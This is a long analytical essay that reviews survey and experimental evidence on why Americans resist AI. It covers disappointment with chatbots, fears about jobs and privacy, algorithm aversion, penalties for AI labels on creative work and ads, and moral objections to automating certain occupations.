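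Lack of interest is the most common major reason people give for not using chatbots, but it isn't opposition. Uninterested people would add to opposition only if someone forced AI on them or they disliked it for another reason. Most don't expect to change their minds soon, as 67% said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year and 40% said they were not at all likely to.

Gallup gave workers a list of reasons in its survey of 23,717 American employees, which ran from 4 to 19 February 2026. *AI in the Workplace* (Kemp, 2026) reports the answers of those whose employers make AI available. Among those who never use it, 46% preferred to keep working the way they do now, 43% worried about privacy and security, 43% were ethically opposed to AI, and 39% didn't believe it could help with their work. Occasional users were about as likely to cite habit and privacy, but fewer were ethically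 opposed (25%) or doubted its usefulness (22%).

Ethical opposition is about as common among these non-users as the belief that AI is useless for their jobs. Not all of it is objection to AI in principle. An employee who refuses AI because companies trained it on artists' work without paying them may tick "ethically opposed", yet might be satisfied if the artists were paid. *'I don't need help'* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports that about a quarter of these non-users had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, which is the survey's clearest measure of disappointment. Fear of losing their jobs was a less common reason for avoiding it.

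The workers interviewed do not fit easily into one group. Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Louisiana, uses ChatGPT to make her letters more diplomatic but finds that it makes things up when she does legal research. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, resents the idea that she needs help making PowerPoint slides, a skill that took her time to learn. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, regularly uses AI to find services for his patients and expects it to replace him. He has been asking chatbots how to save for retirement. A better product would make Bloch happier but bring Segal's replacement closer.

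### Ticking a risk and thinking of one

The October 2026 Ipsos poll asked people to rate risks from a list. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the shares who saw a "high risk" of each:

- 73% of AI hacking secure computer systems;
- 65% of AI eliminating many jobs;
- 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI;
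- 54% of greater economic inequality;
- 33% of human extinction.

The five risks did not include AI working badly, so people disappointed with AI had no way to say so. Majorities of both parties and every age group saw a high risk of hacking. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of inequality (66% to 36%) and extinction (40% to 24%).

Some of these numbers depend heavily on whether the question mentions job loss. When people in Pew's high-risk group wrote their own answers, only 9% mentioned it, or about 5% of all adults. Yet 65% of the Ipsos sample rated the risk of job loss high, and the share is higher still when pollsters ask for a prediction. McClain and Park found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs within ten years. So most people who are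 asked expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but few name job loss as their main reason for thinking AI is risky.

Answers about extinction show the same gap. About 9% of Pew's high-risk group, again roughly 5% of all adults, wrote about AI taking over, compared with the third of Ipsos respondents who rated extinction a high risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called extinction by AI likely but just 6% listed AI among their top two issues. "Don't care" is probably too harsh, since some of those voters may think that nothing they could vote for would help, and others may not have considered the matter until a pollster raised it. But the 27% is still a poor measure of how many people oppose AI because they fear extinction.

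Trends within one poll are safer to compare, because the prompting is the same each time. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents who said AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose by 11 points. The share who said they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever stayed near 76%. Doubt about accuracy was already so common that it had little room to grow, but it can't account for the increase in pessimism, while fear about jobs might. These are national totals, so they don't show whether the same people changed their minds on both questions.

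People worry more about the job market than about their own jobs. Only 30% of employed respondents in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

Experience with AI also affects some expectations but not others. In its two 2026 surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The table compares the answers of people who had not used AI in the past month with those of heavy users.

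| Area | Expect harm: non-users | Expect harm: heavy users | Expect benefit: non-users | Expect benefit: heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 6% | 7% |
| Jobs | 58% | 57% | 7% | 16% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 49% | 7% | 19% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 31% | 14% | 44% |
| Government services | 40% | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Medical research | 27% | 10% | 31% | 72% |

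Heavy users are much more hopeful than people who never use AI about whether it can do useful things, but they are just as pessimistic about privacy and jobs. This is roughly what we would expect if using AI reduced disappointment but not worry about danger. The comparison doesn't prove this, since people who already liked AI were more likely to become heavy users. But if a general liking for AI explained the whole pattern, heavy users should be less worried about privacy and jobs too.

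### Why the youngest adults use AI most and worry

In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), the younger group was more likely to expect AI to be bad for society (48% against 35%) and bad for them personally (37% against 28%). Part of the gap is due to uncertainty, since 21% of the oldest group weren't sure about AI's effect on society, compared with 8% of the youngest. On Pew's question about concern and excitement, the oldest adults were still the most worried, at 59% compared with 55% of the youngest. Young adults worry most about where AI is heading, and their worry has grown fastest.

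Young adults trust AI more than their elders do, the opposite of what we would expect if poor products were the cause. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 26% of Gen Z (born from 1997) trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. Feeling forced doesn't explain it either. Kennedy and colleagues found that 42% of under-30s felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, compared with 74% of people aged 65 and over.

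Worry about work is a better explanation for young people's fading enthusiasm for AI. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggests in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that AI has made entry-level jobs harder to find. The share of under-30s who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, though McClain and Park note that this only brought them level with adults aged 30 to 64. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about people's own jobs, 29% of under-30s feared losing work or hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49, so fear for their own pay can't fully explain young people's views.

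Another explanation is that young people see what AI does to their own minds. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 1,572 young people, conducted from 24 February to 4 March 2026. In the survey, 83% of Gen Z adults and 74% of schoolchildren said AI designed to finish tasks faster was likely to make learning harder. Pew's figures on creativity fit this. Among adults under 30, 25% said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it. Among chatbot users, about 30% of those under 30 said their creativity had suffered, compared with about 23% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 9% of those aged 65 and over.

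These people are describing a harm rather than a bad product. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays gets a passable essay but worries that she'll never learn to write one. She may keep using it anyway, because her classmates do. The most common answer in Pew's survey was a broader version of this fear, that people will become dependent on AI and think less. Kennedy and colleagues found the fear strongest among the young, with 61% of under-30s expecting AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of the oldest group.

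The Walton Family Foundation (2026), which commissioned the Gen Z survey, reports that even young people who use AI every day became less positive about it over the past year, although they still liked it better than their peers did. Across the whole sample, the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who said it made them angry rose from 22% to 31%.

Concern about the environment also contributes to opposition. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of under-30s expected AI to harm environmental protection, nearly twice the 35% of people aged 65 and over. Opposition among under-30s has several sources, and better chatbots would address very few of them.

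### Where opinion is warmer

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed than in the United States. Product quality probably doesn't explain the difference. People in much of the world use the same few chatbots, which generally work best in English, so Americans should be among the least disappointed.

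Danger doesn't easily explain the gap either. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten South Koreans as much as Americans, and hackers work across borders. But some dangers differ by country. Losing a job is worse where health insurance often comes with the job, as in the United States.

Trust in institutions may explain more of the difference. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that opinion depends on more than the technology's performance. People tend to accept AI where it helps a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and to resist it where it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights, as in surveillance. Trust in a diagnostic tool may come partly from trust in the health system that uses it. That would fit the argument that Americans are judging AI by their memories of lost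 industries and expensive housing.

Research on this point is limited. More than a quarter of the studies in the review covered the United States, and only about a tenth compared several countries. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12% on survey experiments, so most can show that trust and acceptance go together but not which comes first.

### Reasons that come afterwards

The discussion so far assumes that people know why they dislike AI, but they may feel the dislike first and look for a reason when somebody asks. Someone with a moral objection, for example, may find it easier to tell a pollster that AI makes mistakes.

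Some of the reasons are second-hand. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A fear learned from a film can still be sincere, and naming the film may be the quickest way to describe it. But people who got the idea from *The Terminator* had it before there were any chatbots to judge, and improving the products won't address it.

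Hypothetical questions avoid part of this problem because people don't have to explain themselves. In 2025 Pew Research Center asked whether people would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. 54% said they never would, down from 63% the year before. The share saying yes stayed at 13%, so the net shift was from "never" to "not sure". Pew also found that 73% wanted to keep AI entirely out of advice on religious faith. For judging whether two people could fall in love, the figure was 66%, but for weather forecasts it was only 12%. Some of those who rejected AI advice about God may think the advice would be bad, and others that a machine shouldn't give any, but Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

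A question in the Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey comes closer to the counterfactual test by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. In that case, 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and 81% would want both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a sign of how little people trust AI. It could also reflect a sensible wish for a second opinion, or for somebody to hold responsible if the scan is misread. Most people were willing to let a more accurate AI read their scans as long as a doctor read them too.

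## What consumers do when they meet AI

Customers' actions are better evidence of how strongly they feel than their poll answers, because changing banks over a bad chatbot takes more effort than giving a pollster an angry answer. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving *exit* and staying to complain *voice*. Voice against AI is easy to find, but exit is harder to identify, partly because people who leave seldom explain why. Some figures that appear to measure exit actually count people who predicted they would leave.

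### Customer service chatbots

Poor quality is easiest to document in customer service, where many people meet an AI system they didn't choose. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) describes a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. About four in five people who had used AI for customer service saw some benefit from it, but nearly one in five saw none, almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

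Qualtrics also found that 47% of bad experiences lead customers to spend less, and 30% of customers say nothing to anyone after a bad experience. These figures cover bad experiences of every kind, so they don't measure how many people left because of a chatbot. They suggest that a company counting complaints will miss many customers who leave without complaining.

The poll behind *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) asked 1,001 American adults what they would do, so it doesn't show that customers are already leaving, as the headline claims. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, paid for the poll. More than half of respondents said they had tried to get around a chatbot, and 44% of those had shouted "human" or "person" at one. These answers describe past behavior, at least as people remember it, but someone shouting for a human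 is still trying to deal with the same company. About 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. If they meant it, most of their opposition is disappointment, though Parloa has an interest in that answer.

Gartner (2026) asked 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 about their latest contact with a company's customer service. It reports that 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used one. Gartner blames earlier chatbots that misunderstood people or made it harder to reach a person. Some of the gap probably exists because some of the companies had no chatbot. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Like the 49% figure, this relies on customers predicting their own behavior, but if it is even roughly right, people stay disappointed long after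 a company has fixed the fault.

Meanwhile, customers are taking their service problems to other AI tools, perhaps including some customers who avoid company chatbots. In an earlier release from the same survey, Gartner (2026) found that customers were about three times as likely to use an outside generative AI tool as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022.

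Outside tools may be better, but they also differ in who chose them and whose interests they serve. A company can use its chatbot to keep callers away from expensive staff, and customers seem to know this. In Gartner's survey, 87% said that access to a human agent was essential when companies use generative AI, and half of Qualtrics' respondents worried that AI would keep them from reaching one. A more accurate chatbot would address only part of that complaint. An easy way to reach a person might address more of it, which suggests that customers object partly to being made to use the chatbot.

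### Companies that backed down

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the usual example of a firm that automated its customer service and regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. According to Fortune (2024), repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and the average conversation took two minutes instead of 11. Klarna presented this as better service, but repeat inquiries may have fallen because customers gave up rather than because the chatbot solved their problems.

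In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He promised in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* that "there will be always a human if you want".

Press accounts of a U-turn overstate Klarna's change. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. PYMNTS describes a pilot meant to replace outsourced human agents, so at least some of the change swapped one group of people for another.

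Siemiatkowski was judging quality, and his remarks don't include a count of customers who left. The value of purchases through Klarna was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, by 24% in the United States and 7% elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). Klarna could have lost customers over its chatbot while gaining more for other reasons. But it evidently doesn't think its customers have turned against AI, since Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a new AI assistant that finds products and buys them for customers.

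In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs under pressure from its staff rather than its customers. It had planned the cuts after introducing a voice bot, and it apologised to the workers. Their union had disputed the bank's claim that the bot was reducing the number of calls.

McDonald's in the Netherlands also backed down, withdrawing an AI-generated Christmas advertisement in December 2025, a few days after releasing it, because viewers mocked it online. Viewers also mocked Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advertisement in 2024, but the company made another one in 2025. These viewers used voice (complaining). It would be very hard to tell whether they also chose exit (buying less), because Christmas sales depend on so many things besides one advertisement.

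### Deezer's AI music

Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports figures published by Deezer, a French music streaming service. In October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams, but the figures don't show that people have heard AI music and don't want it.

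Deezer leaves tracks that it detects as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and its own playlists, and between January 2025 and August 2026 it excluded more than 42 million of them. Most listeners never get the chance to turn these tracks down, because they have to look for one or come across it some other way. The low share of streams that AI tracks get is therefore partly a result of Deezer's policy.

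Most of the uploads probably weren't meant for listeners. Deezer says people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud by collecting royalties on fake plays, and it found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. The number of uploads therefore reflects how little it costs to attempt fraud more than how much AI music is competing for attention. Genuine listening is also lower than the headline figure. If 85% of current AI streams were fraudulent, it would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of Deezer's total.

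The comparison is also lopsided because it sets one day's new uploads against streams of everything on the service, including decades of older songs. A new track by an unknown human band presumably gets few plays too. A fair test would compare how many listeners skipped new AI tracks and new human tracks that Deezer recommended equally often.

Listeners can't reject AI music unless they recognise it. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people couldn't tell which was which. If they had to classify all three songs, flipping a coin for each would have been right one time in eight, so a 3% success rate suggests the AI songs misled people.

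*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track in their playlists. The two figures come from different groups, and a single track in a large collection was enough to be counted. Still, many people seem to be keeping AI music without knowing it, which shows neither acceptance nor rejection.

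Better evidence may come from a switch that Deezer plans to introduce by the end of 2026 to remove AI tracks from search results. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users said they wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier. The share who turn the switch on will show how many care enough to change a setting.

### Algorithm aversion

Well before ChatGPT, psychologists were studying people who give up on a machine after one bad experience. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on whether a statistical model or a person would make better forecasts. In most of their experiments, the forecasts were of how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants first saw forecasts made by the model, a human, both or neither. They then chose whose future forecasts would determine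 their pay.

People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the human and even when they had seen it win. After seeing both make the same mistake, participants lost confidence in the model faster than in the person, a reaction called *algorithm aversion*.

People who hadn't seen the model at work were more willing to bet on it, so participants were reacting to its errors rather than to algorithms in general. Algorithm aversion is therefore a form of disappointment, but one that is hard to reverse, because the model was already the better choice when people abandoned it. To win them back, a company would have to improve the product and persuade them to look at it again. Gartner's 27% suggests that few would look.

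Later studies narrowed the finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), however, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice on estimates and forecasts when they thought it came from an algorithm. The results are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it err.

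Consumers' reactions to AI also depend on the task. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues review research showing that people especially resist letting AI make moral decisions. For these decisions, people want a human mind that understands the situation and someone to hold responsible.

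Their own five studies found an exception. Consumers rated AI above humans when it enforced moral rules that somebody else had already set, such as a ban on forced labour in a company's supply chain. Consumers suspected human enforcers, but not the AI, of having ulterior motives. This is odd if distrust of technology companies drives opposition, because a company chooses and runs the AI too.

A general aversion to algorithms therefore can't explain why people avoid customer service chatbots, but the research helps explain why complaints go badly when a bot handles them. A customer disputing a charge often wants somebody to use judgement or make an exception, has usually seen a bot fail before, and can't adjust what the bot does.

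### The label penalty

Algorithm aversion starts when people see an algorithm make an error, but people also rate AI lower when they have seen no error. The *label penalty* is the drop in people's ratings of a product or text when they are told that AI made it. Since only the label changes, researchers can measure dislike of AI's involvement separately from dislike of its work.

The largest set of experiments is by Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Across 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, they asked 27,491 participants to rate poems and stories. They randomly told some participants that AI had written the text and others that a person had. In most of the experiments, the supposed human author was "a participant in a prior study", not a famous writer. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing,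 Berg Research Finds*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average.

ChatGPT wrote the text in all but one experiment, so readers who knew this may have been better at spotting its weaknesses. The remaining experiment addressed this possibility by using stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022, according to the paper's *Online Appendix*. Readers who believed that AI had written one of these stories scored it 0.393 points lower on appeal. Those who believed that a person had written it with AI's help scored it 0.390 points lower, so believing that a person was involved made almost no difference.

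The researchers tried many ways to reduce the penalty for the AI label, and none worked reliably. They gave the AI a name and a face, described it as a tool, and asked readers to judge objective quality instead of artistry. In one experiment, participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities, and the penalty stayed about the same. A label can work as a hint about quality, much as a cheap bottle makes wine taste worse. But if readers were marking the text down only because they assumed AI writes badly, the article should have reduced the penalty.

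Authenticity was the best explanation the researchers found. In every experiment that measured it, readers found the labelled text less authentic, and once the researchers accounted for this, the label no longer made a significant difference. This doesn't prove authenticity was the cause, since readers who already disliked a text might also call it inauthentic. Two experiments also measured whether readers felt AI threatened their identity, but this did not explain the penalty. Familiarity with AI made no consistent difference either, as we would expect if readers weren't reacting to their own past disappointments with it.

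The penalty for AI authorship looks more like a mild objection of principle, or a belief that a human author is part of what makes a story worth reading. It isn't mainly about poor quality, and there is little sign in these experiments that it is about danger. It is also small. A reader who would have given a story 5 out of 7 gives it about 4.7, which is far from refusing to read it.

The only experiment in the series that tested payment was inconclusive. Its 864 participants could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label made no significant difference to whether they did. But the plain label didn't significantly lower their ratings either, so the experiment can't show whether people who rate AI writing lower will still pay for it.

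Experiments with products and advertisements have produced larger effects. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes one in which two groups read descriptions of a television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that saw those words was less inclined to buy it. Mesut Cicek, who led the study, attributes this to lower emotional trust. The experiment measured stated willingness to buy, which can differ greatly from actual purchases.

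The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports an experiment that researchers at New York University and Emory University ran with real online advertisements. Without a label, advertisements made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks than those by human designers. When the researchers disclosed that AI was involved, the click rate was 31.5% lower than for unlabelled human advertisements. If the two figures cover the same AI advertisements, the label reduced their clicks by about 42%. People click on so few advertisements that even a faint distaste for AI could have a large effect on the click rate.

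The strongest evidence on actual buying comes from an Asian car-sales website with 152,634 users. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues added summaries of customer reviews to the pages for cars, which cost about $62,000 on average. They varied whether the summary included the car's weaknesses and whether a label credited AI or a human editor. Each group had 21,000 to 23,000 users, so the counts are roughly comparable across groups.

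| Summary shown | Label | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

When the summary covered both strengths and weaknesses, the AI label raised the rate of dealer appointments by nearly a fifth but cut purchases almost in half, from 70 to 38. These purchase counts are small, but the gap is about three times what chance would typically produce.

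Choi and colleagues think shoppers found the AI summary more believable because they assumed AI had read every review, so the strengths it listed drew them to the dealer and the weaknesses put them off when it was time to pay. If so, the label reduced sales because people trusted the AI, which is the opposite of a label penalty. This explanation fits the result for summaries that listed only strengths, where purchases were about the same with the AI label (87) as without it (85). But shoppers bought most often when the label credited a human editor, whichever summary they saw, so some preference for people may also have affected sales.

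Labels can also have almost no effect. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter barely changed, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from. Experiments that put the label directly in front of participants may therefore overstate how much labels matter to people scrolling through the news.

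### Using AI and resenting it

Consumers do rate AI less favorably, but they are also using more of it, both in the United States and elsewhere. About half of American adults now use chatbots. In the 2026 survey for Deezer, 49% of people across the eight countries used AI at least weekly, up 13 points in a year, but only 17% said they trusted it. Over the same period, the share of Americans who thought AI was a valuable tool for making music fell 17 points, to 37%.

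These trends are compatible if people judge the AI they use differently from the AI that others use on them. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter knows what she asked for and can fix the result. When an employer sends her an automated rejection, she didn't ask for it and can't fix it. Gartner's customers made a similar distinction when they chose outside tools over company chatbots. Wendel's respondents made a related one about musicians. While 45% accepted a favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, 54% found it unacceptable to create a whole track with little human involvement.

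Rising use also overstates how welcome AI is, since some of it is barely voluntary. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their most common complaints about their own use were inaccuracy and unwanted intrusion, with six mentions each. One educator found Microsoft's Copilot assistant "very needy" and was constantly trying to get rid of it at work. If a survey asked only whether people had used AI that week, readers could easily mistake this educator's "yes" for approval.

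## Whether opposition falls when AI gets better

If people oppose AI mainly because it disappoints them, opposition should fall as AI improves. Researchers have tested this by asking Americans to imagine better AI, and AI's actual progress between 2023 and 2026 allows a rougher test. The answers people gave about imagined AI seem to conflict. In one survey, support for handing jobs to machines nearly doubled when people imagined machines that did the jobs better. In another project, most opponents of AI said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial.

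### Imagining AI that does the job better

Simon Friis and James Riley designed their 2025 survey to separate objections to AI's performance from objections of principle. They used quotas to match their 2,357 participants to the census, a weaker method than random sampling. Each participant read official descriptions of ten occupations, drawn at random from a list of 940. For each occupation, they said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist the people who do the job, and whether it should take over the core tasks completely. They then answered again, imagining AI that outperformed humans at those tasks for much less money. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) describe this procedure in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar talk.

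With AI as it was, a majority of raters supported automating 30.0% of the occupations. With the imagined AI, the figure was 58.3%.

Friis and Riley also measured *moral repugnance*, the belief that using AI for a job is wrong however well it performs. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." The researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

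Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the scores. Clergy scored highest, at 5.91, and childcare workers scored 5.86. Couples and family therapists scored 5.64, administrative law judges 5.62 and athletes 5.52. At the other end, transportation planners scored 2.38 and file clerks 2.17.

Friis and Riley estimated a range for each job's average score by repeatedly resampling its ratings. They classified a job as repugnant if the whole range was above 4, permissible if the whole range was below 4, and ambivalent if the range included 4. They classified about 12% of occupations as repugnant.

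That 12% depends partly on how many people rated each job. The 23,570 ratings covered 940 occupations, or about 25 ratings per job. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which would be ordinary on a seven-point scale, a job would need an average score of roughly 4.7 to qualify. With ten times as many raters, 4.2 would be enough, so more jobs would qualify. The 12% is best read as the share of jobs that people clearly find repugnant to automate, and the full share they find repugnant is probably higher.

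The published percentages also allow a fuller breakdown than the doubling alone. The table is based on the assumptions that no job lost its majority when the imagined AI improved and that no repugnant job had a majority.

| Group of occupations | Share | Number of 940 |
|---|---|---|
| A majority already supports automation | 30% | 282 |
| A majority supports it only if AI is better and cheaper | 28% | 266 |
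| No majority even then, but not marked repugnant | 30% | 279 |
| Marked repugnant | 12% | 113 |

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Friis and Riley take the doubling to suggest that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is. The breakdown supports a weaker claim. Some 658 occupations initially lacked majority support, and about 40% of them gained it when AI was better and cheaper. Support may also have risen in the others without reaching half, so performance could matter there too. But for 279 jobs, most people still didn't support using AI that outperformed humans, and the scale doesn't show that moral repugnance was the reason.

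Raters may have opposed AI in those 279 jobs for several reasons. Some may have worried about people losing their pay, which is a fear of harm from AI that succeeds. Others may have wanted a human in charge, or doubted that AI could do what the question supposed. That premise is especially hard to accept for the jobs at the top of the list. If the core of a therapist's work is one person understanding another, "AI that outperforms the therapist" may sound like a contradiction, and a rater who says no might be rejecting the scenario rather than AI itself.

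Even with those gaps, the survey is the best evidence that disappointment explains a good deal of opposition. It also fits poorly with the danger explanation, because support rose for a machine that does the job better for less money, which is what workers afraid for their livelihoods should fear most.

One reason may be that participants were mostly judging other people's jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) covers what workers want for tasks in their own fields, and reports that in arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint of a five-point scale of desire for automation. That sector is an extreme case, and a task is smaller than a job, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable. Still, an illustrator would understandably be more comfortable with automating file clerks' jobs than with automating illustration.

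The survey also described the imagined AI as both better and much cheaper, so its results can't show how many people were won over by quality and how many by price. People who pay for tax advice or legal forms have reason to like a low price even if they think current software is adequate. The same people also answered both versions of the question, one right after the other, which may have led some to raise their rating because a higher rating was so clearly the expected answer.

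Support for automating an occupation is narrower than approval of AI, so a person could support automating all file clerk work and still worry about AI. Pew's respondents wrote about dependence on AI, fakes, and machines that nobody controls, and a survey organised by job leaves out nearly all of these concerns.

### Imagining AI that is safe and beneficial

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and four other psychologists asked people who opposed a use of AI whether they would change their minds if it proved safe and beneficial. This is close to the last step of the counterfactual test, which supposes that the product works and the harm is gone. People who say they would still be opposed are, by their own account, not objecting out of disappointment or fear.

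In the first of the project's four parts, the psychologists analyzed 69,890 headlines that American media published between 2018 and 2024. Moral language appeared in headlines about AI about as often as in those about genetically modified food and vaccines, which have long faced moral opposition, and AI ranked above both. The sharpest rise in moral language came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

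Headlines are the weakest part of the evidence because journalists choose words that will attract readers. A headline about a biased hiring tool can use moral language even if nobody objects to AI in principle. Still, moral language in headlines rose just as AI began to impress ordinary people, and before most of them had used it.

The psychologists then ran three surveys of representative samples of Americans. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* gives the share who opposed AI outright as between 6% and 44%, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave three kinds of answer that psychologists associate with moral conviction:

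- *consequence insensitivity*, meaning that no benefit would change their view;
- *quantity insensitivity*, meaning that a small amount of the activity is as wrong as a large amount;
- *universalism*, meaning that it is wrong for everyone, wherever they live.

If "most" means just over half of opponents, then between 3% and 22% of adults object on principle to a given use of AI. If almost all opponents do, the share could be nearly twice as high, but it would still be a minority. Another version of the paper says that most participants don't oppose AI.

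An earlier version covered four uses and found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. Chatbots were the exception, which matters because they are the kind of AI people know best. Opponents of chatbots seem more willing to be persuaded by results than opponents of the other three uses. Friis and Riley's list of jobs that people find it repugnant to give to AI looks similar, with therapists and judges near the top.

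The final part of the project tested whether moral views predict behaviour. The psychologists gave people from two of the surveys, 75 and 573 days later, a grading task in which they would benefit from using AI. People who had scored one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) higher on the moralization scale used AI 42% less. If the effect compounds, someone two standard deviations above average would use AI about a third as much as the average person.

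People therefore turned down help that was worth something to them, which is better evidence than another survey answer. It shows that their attitude lasted and affected their behaviour, but not that it was based on moral beliefs. Someone who had distrusted technology companies for years would also have scored high in the survey and avoided AI a year and a half later.

### How both findings can be true

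Friis and Riley counted occupations where a majority of all respondents support automation. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues counted opponents who won't change their minds. A made-up group of 100 people judging the same job shows why these measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

| View on automating the job | AI as it is | Better and cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 42 | 53 |
| No strong view | 38 | 30 |
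| Oppose outright | 20 | 17 |

In this group of 100 people, eight without a strong view and three outright opponents come to support automation. This raises support from a minority to a majority, so a researcher counting jobs correctly records the job as one where resistance faded. But 17 of the 20 outright opponents still oppose automation, so a researcher who interviews only opponents correctly reports that 85% of them ignore the consequences.

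The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that support varies from job to job along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. For 30% of jobs to have majority support, average support must be about 42%, and for 58% of jobs to have it, the average must be about 53%. The share of jobs with majority support therefore nearly doubles when only 11 people in 100 change their minds, or about one in five of those who didn't support automation. With a wider spread of 20 points, about 15 people in 100 would have to change their minds, or a quarter of the non-supporters. The spread is a guess, but for any plausible value, most people who don't support automation today still wouldn't support it.

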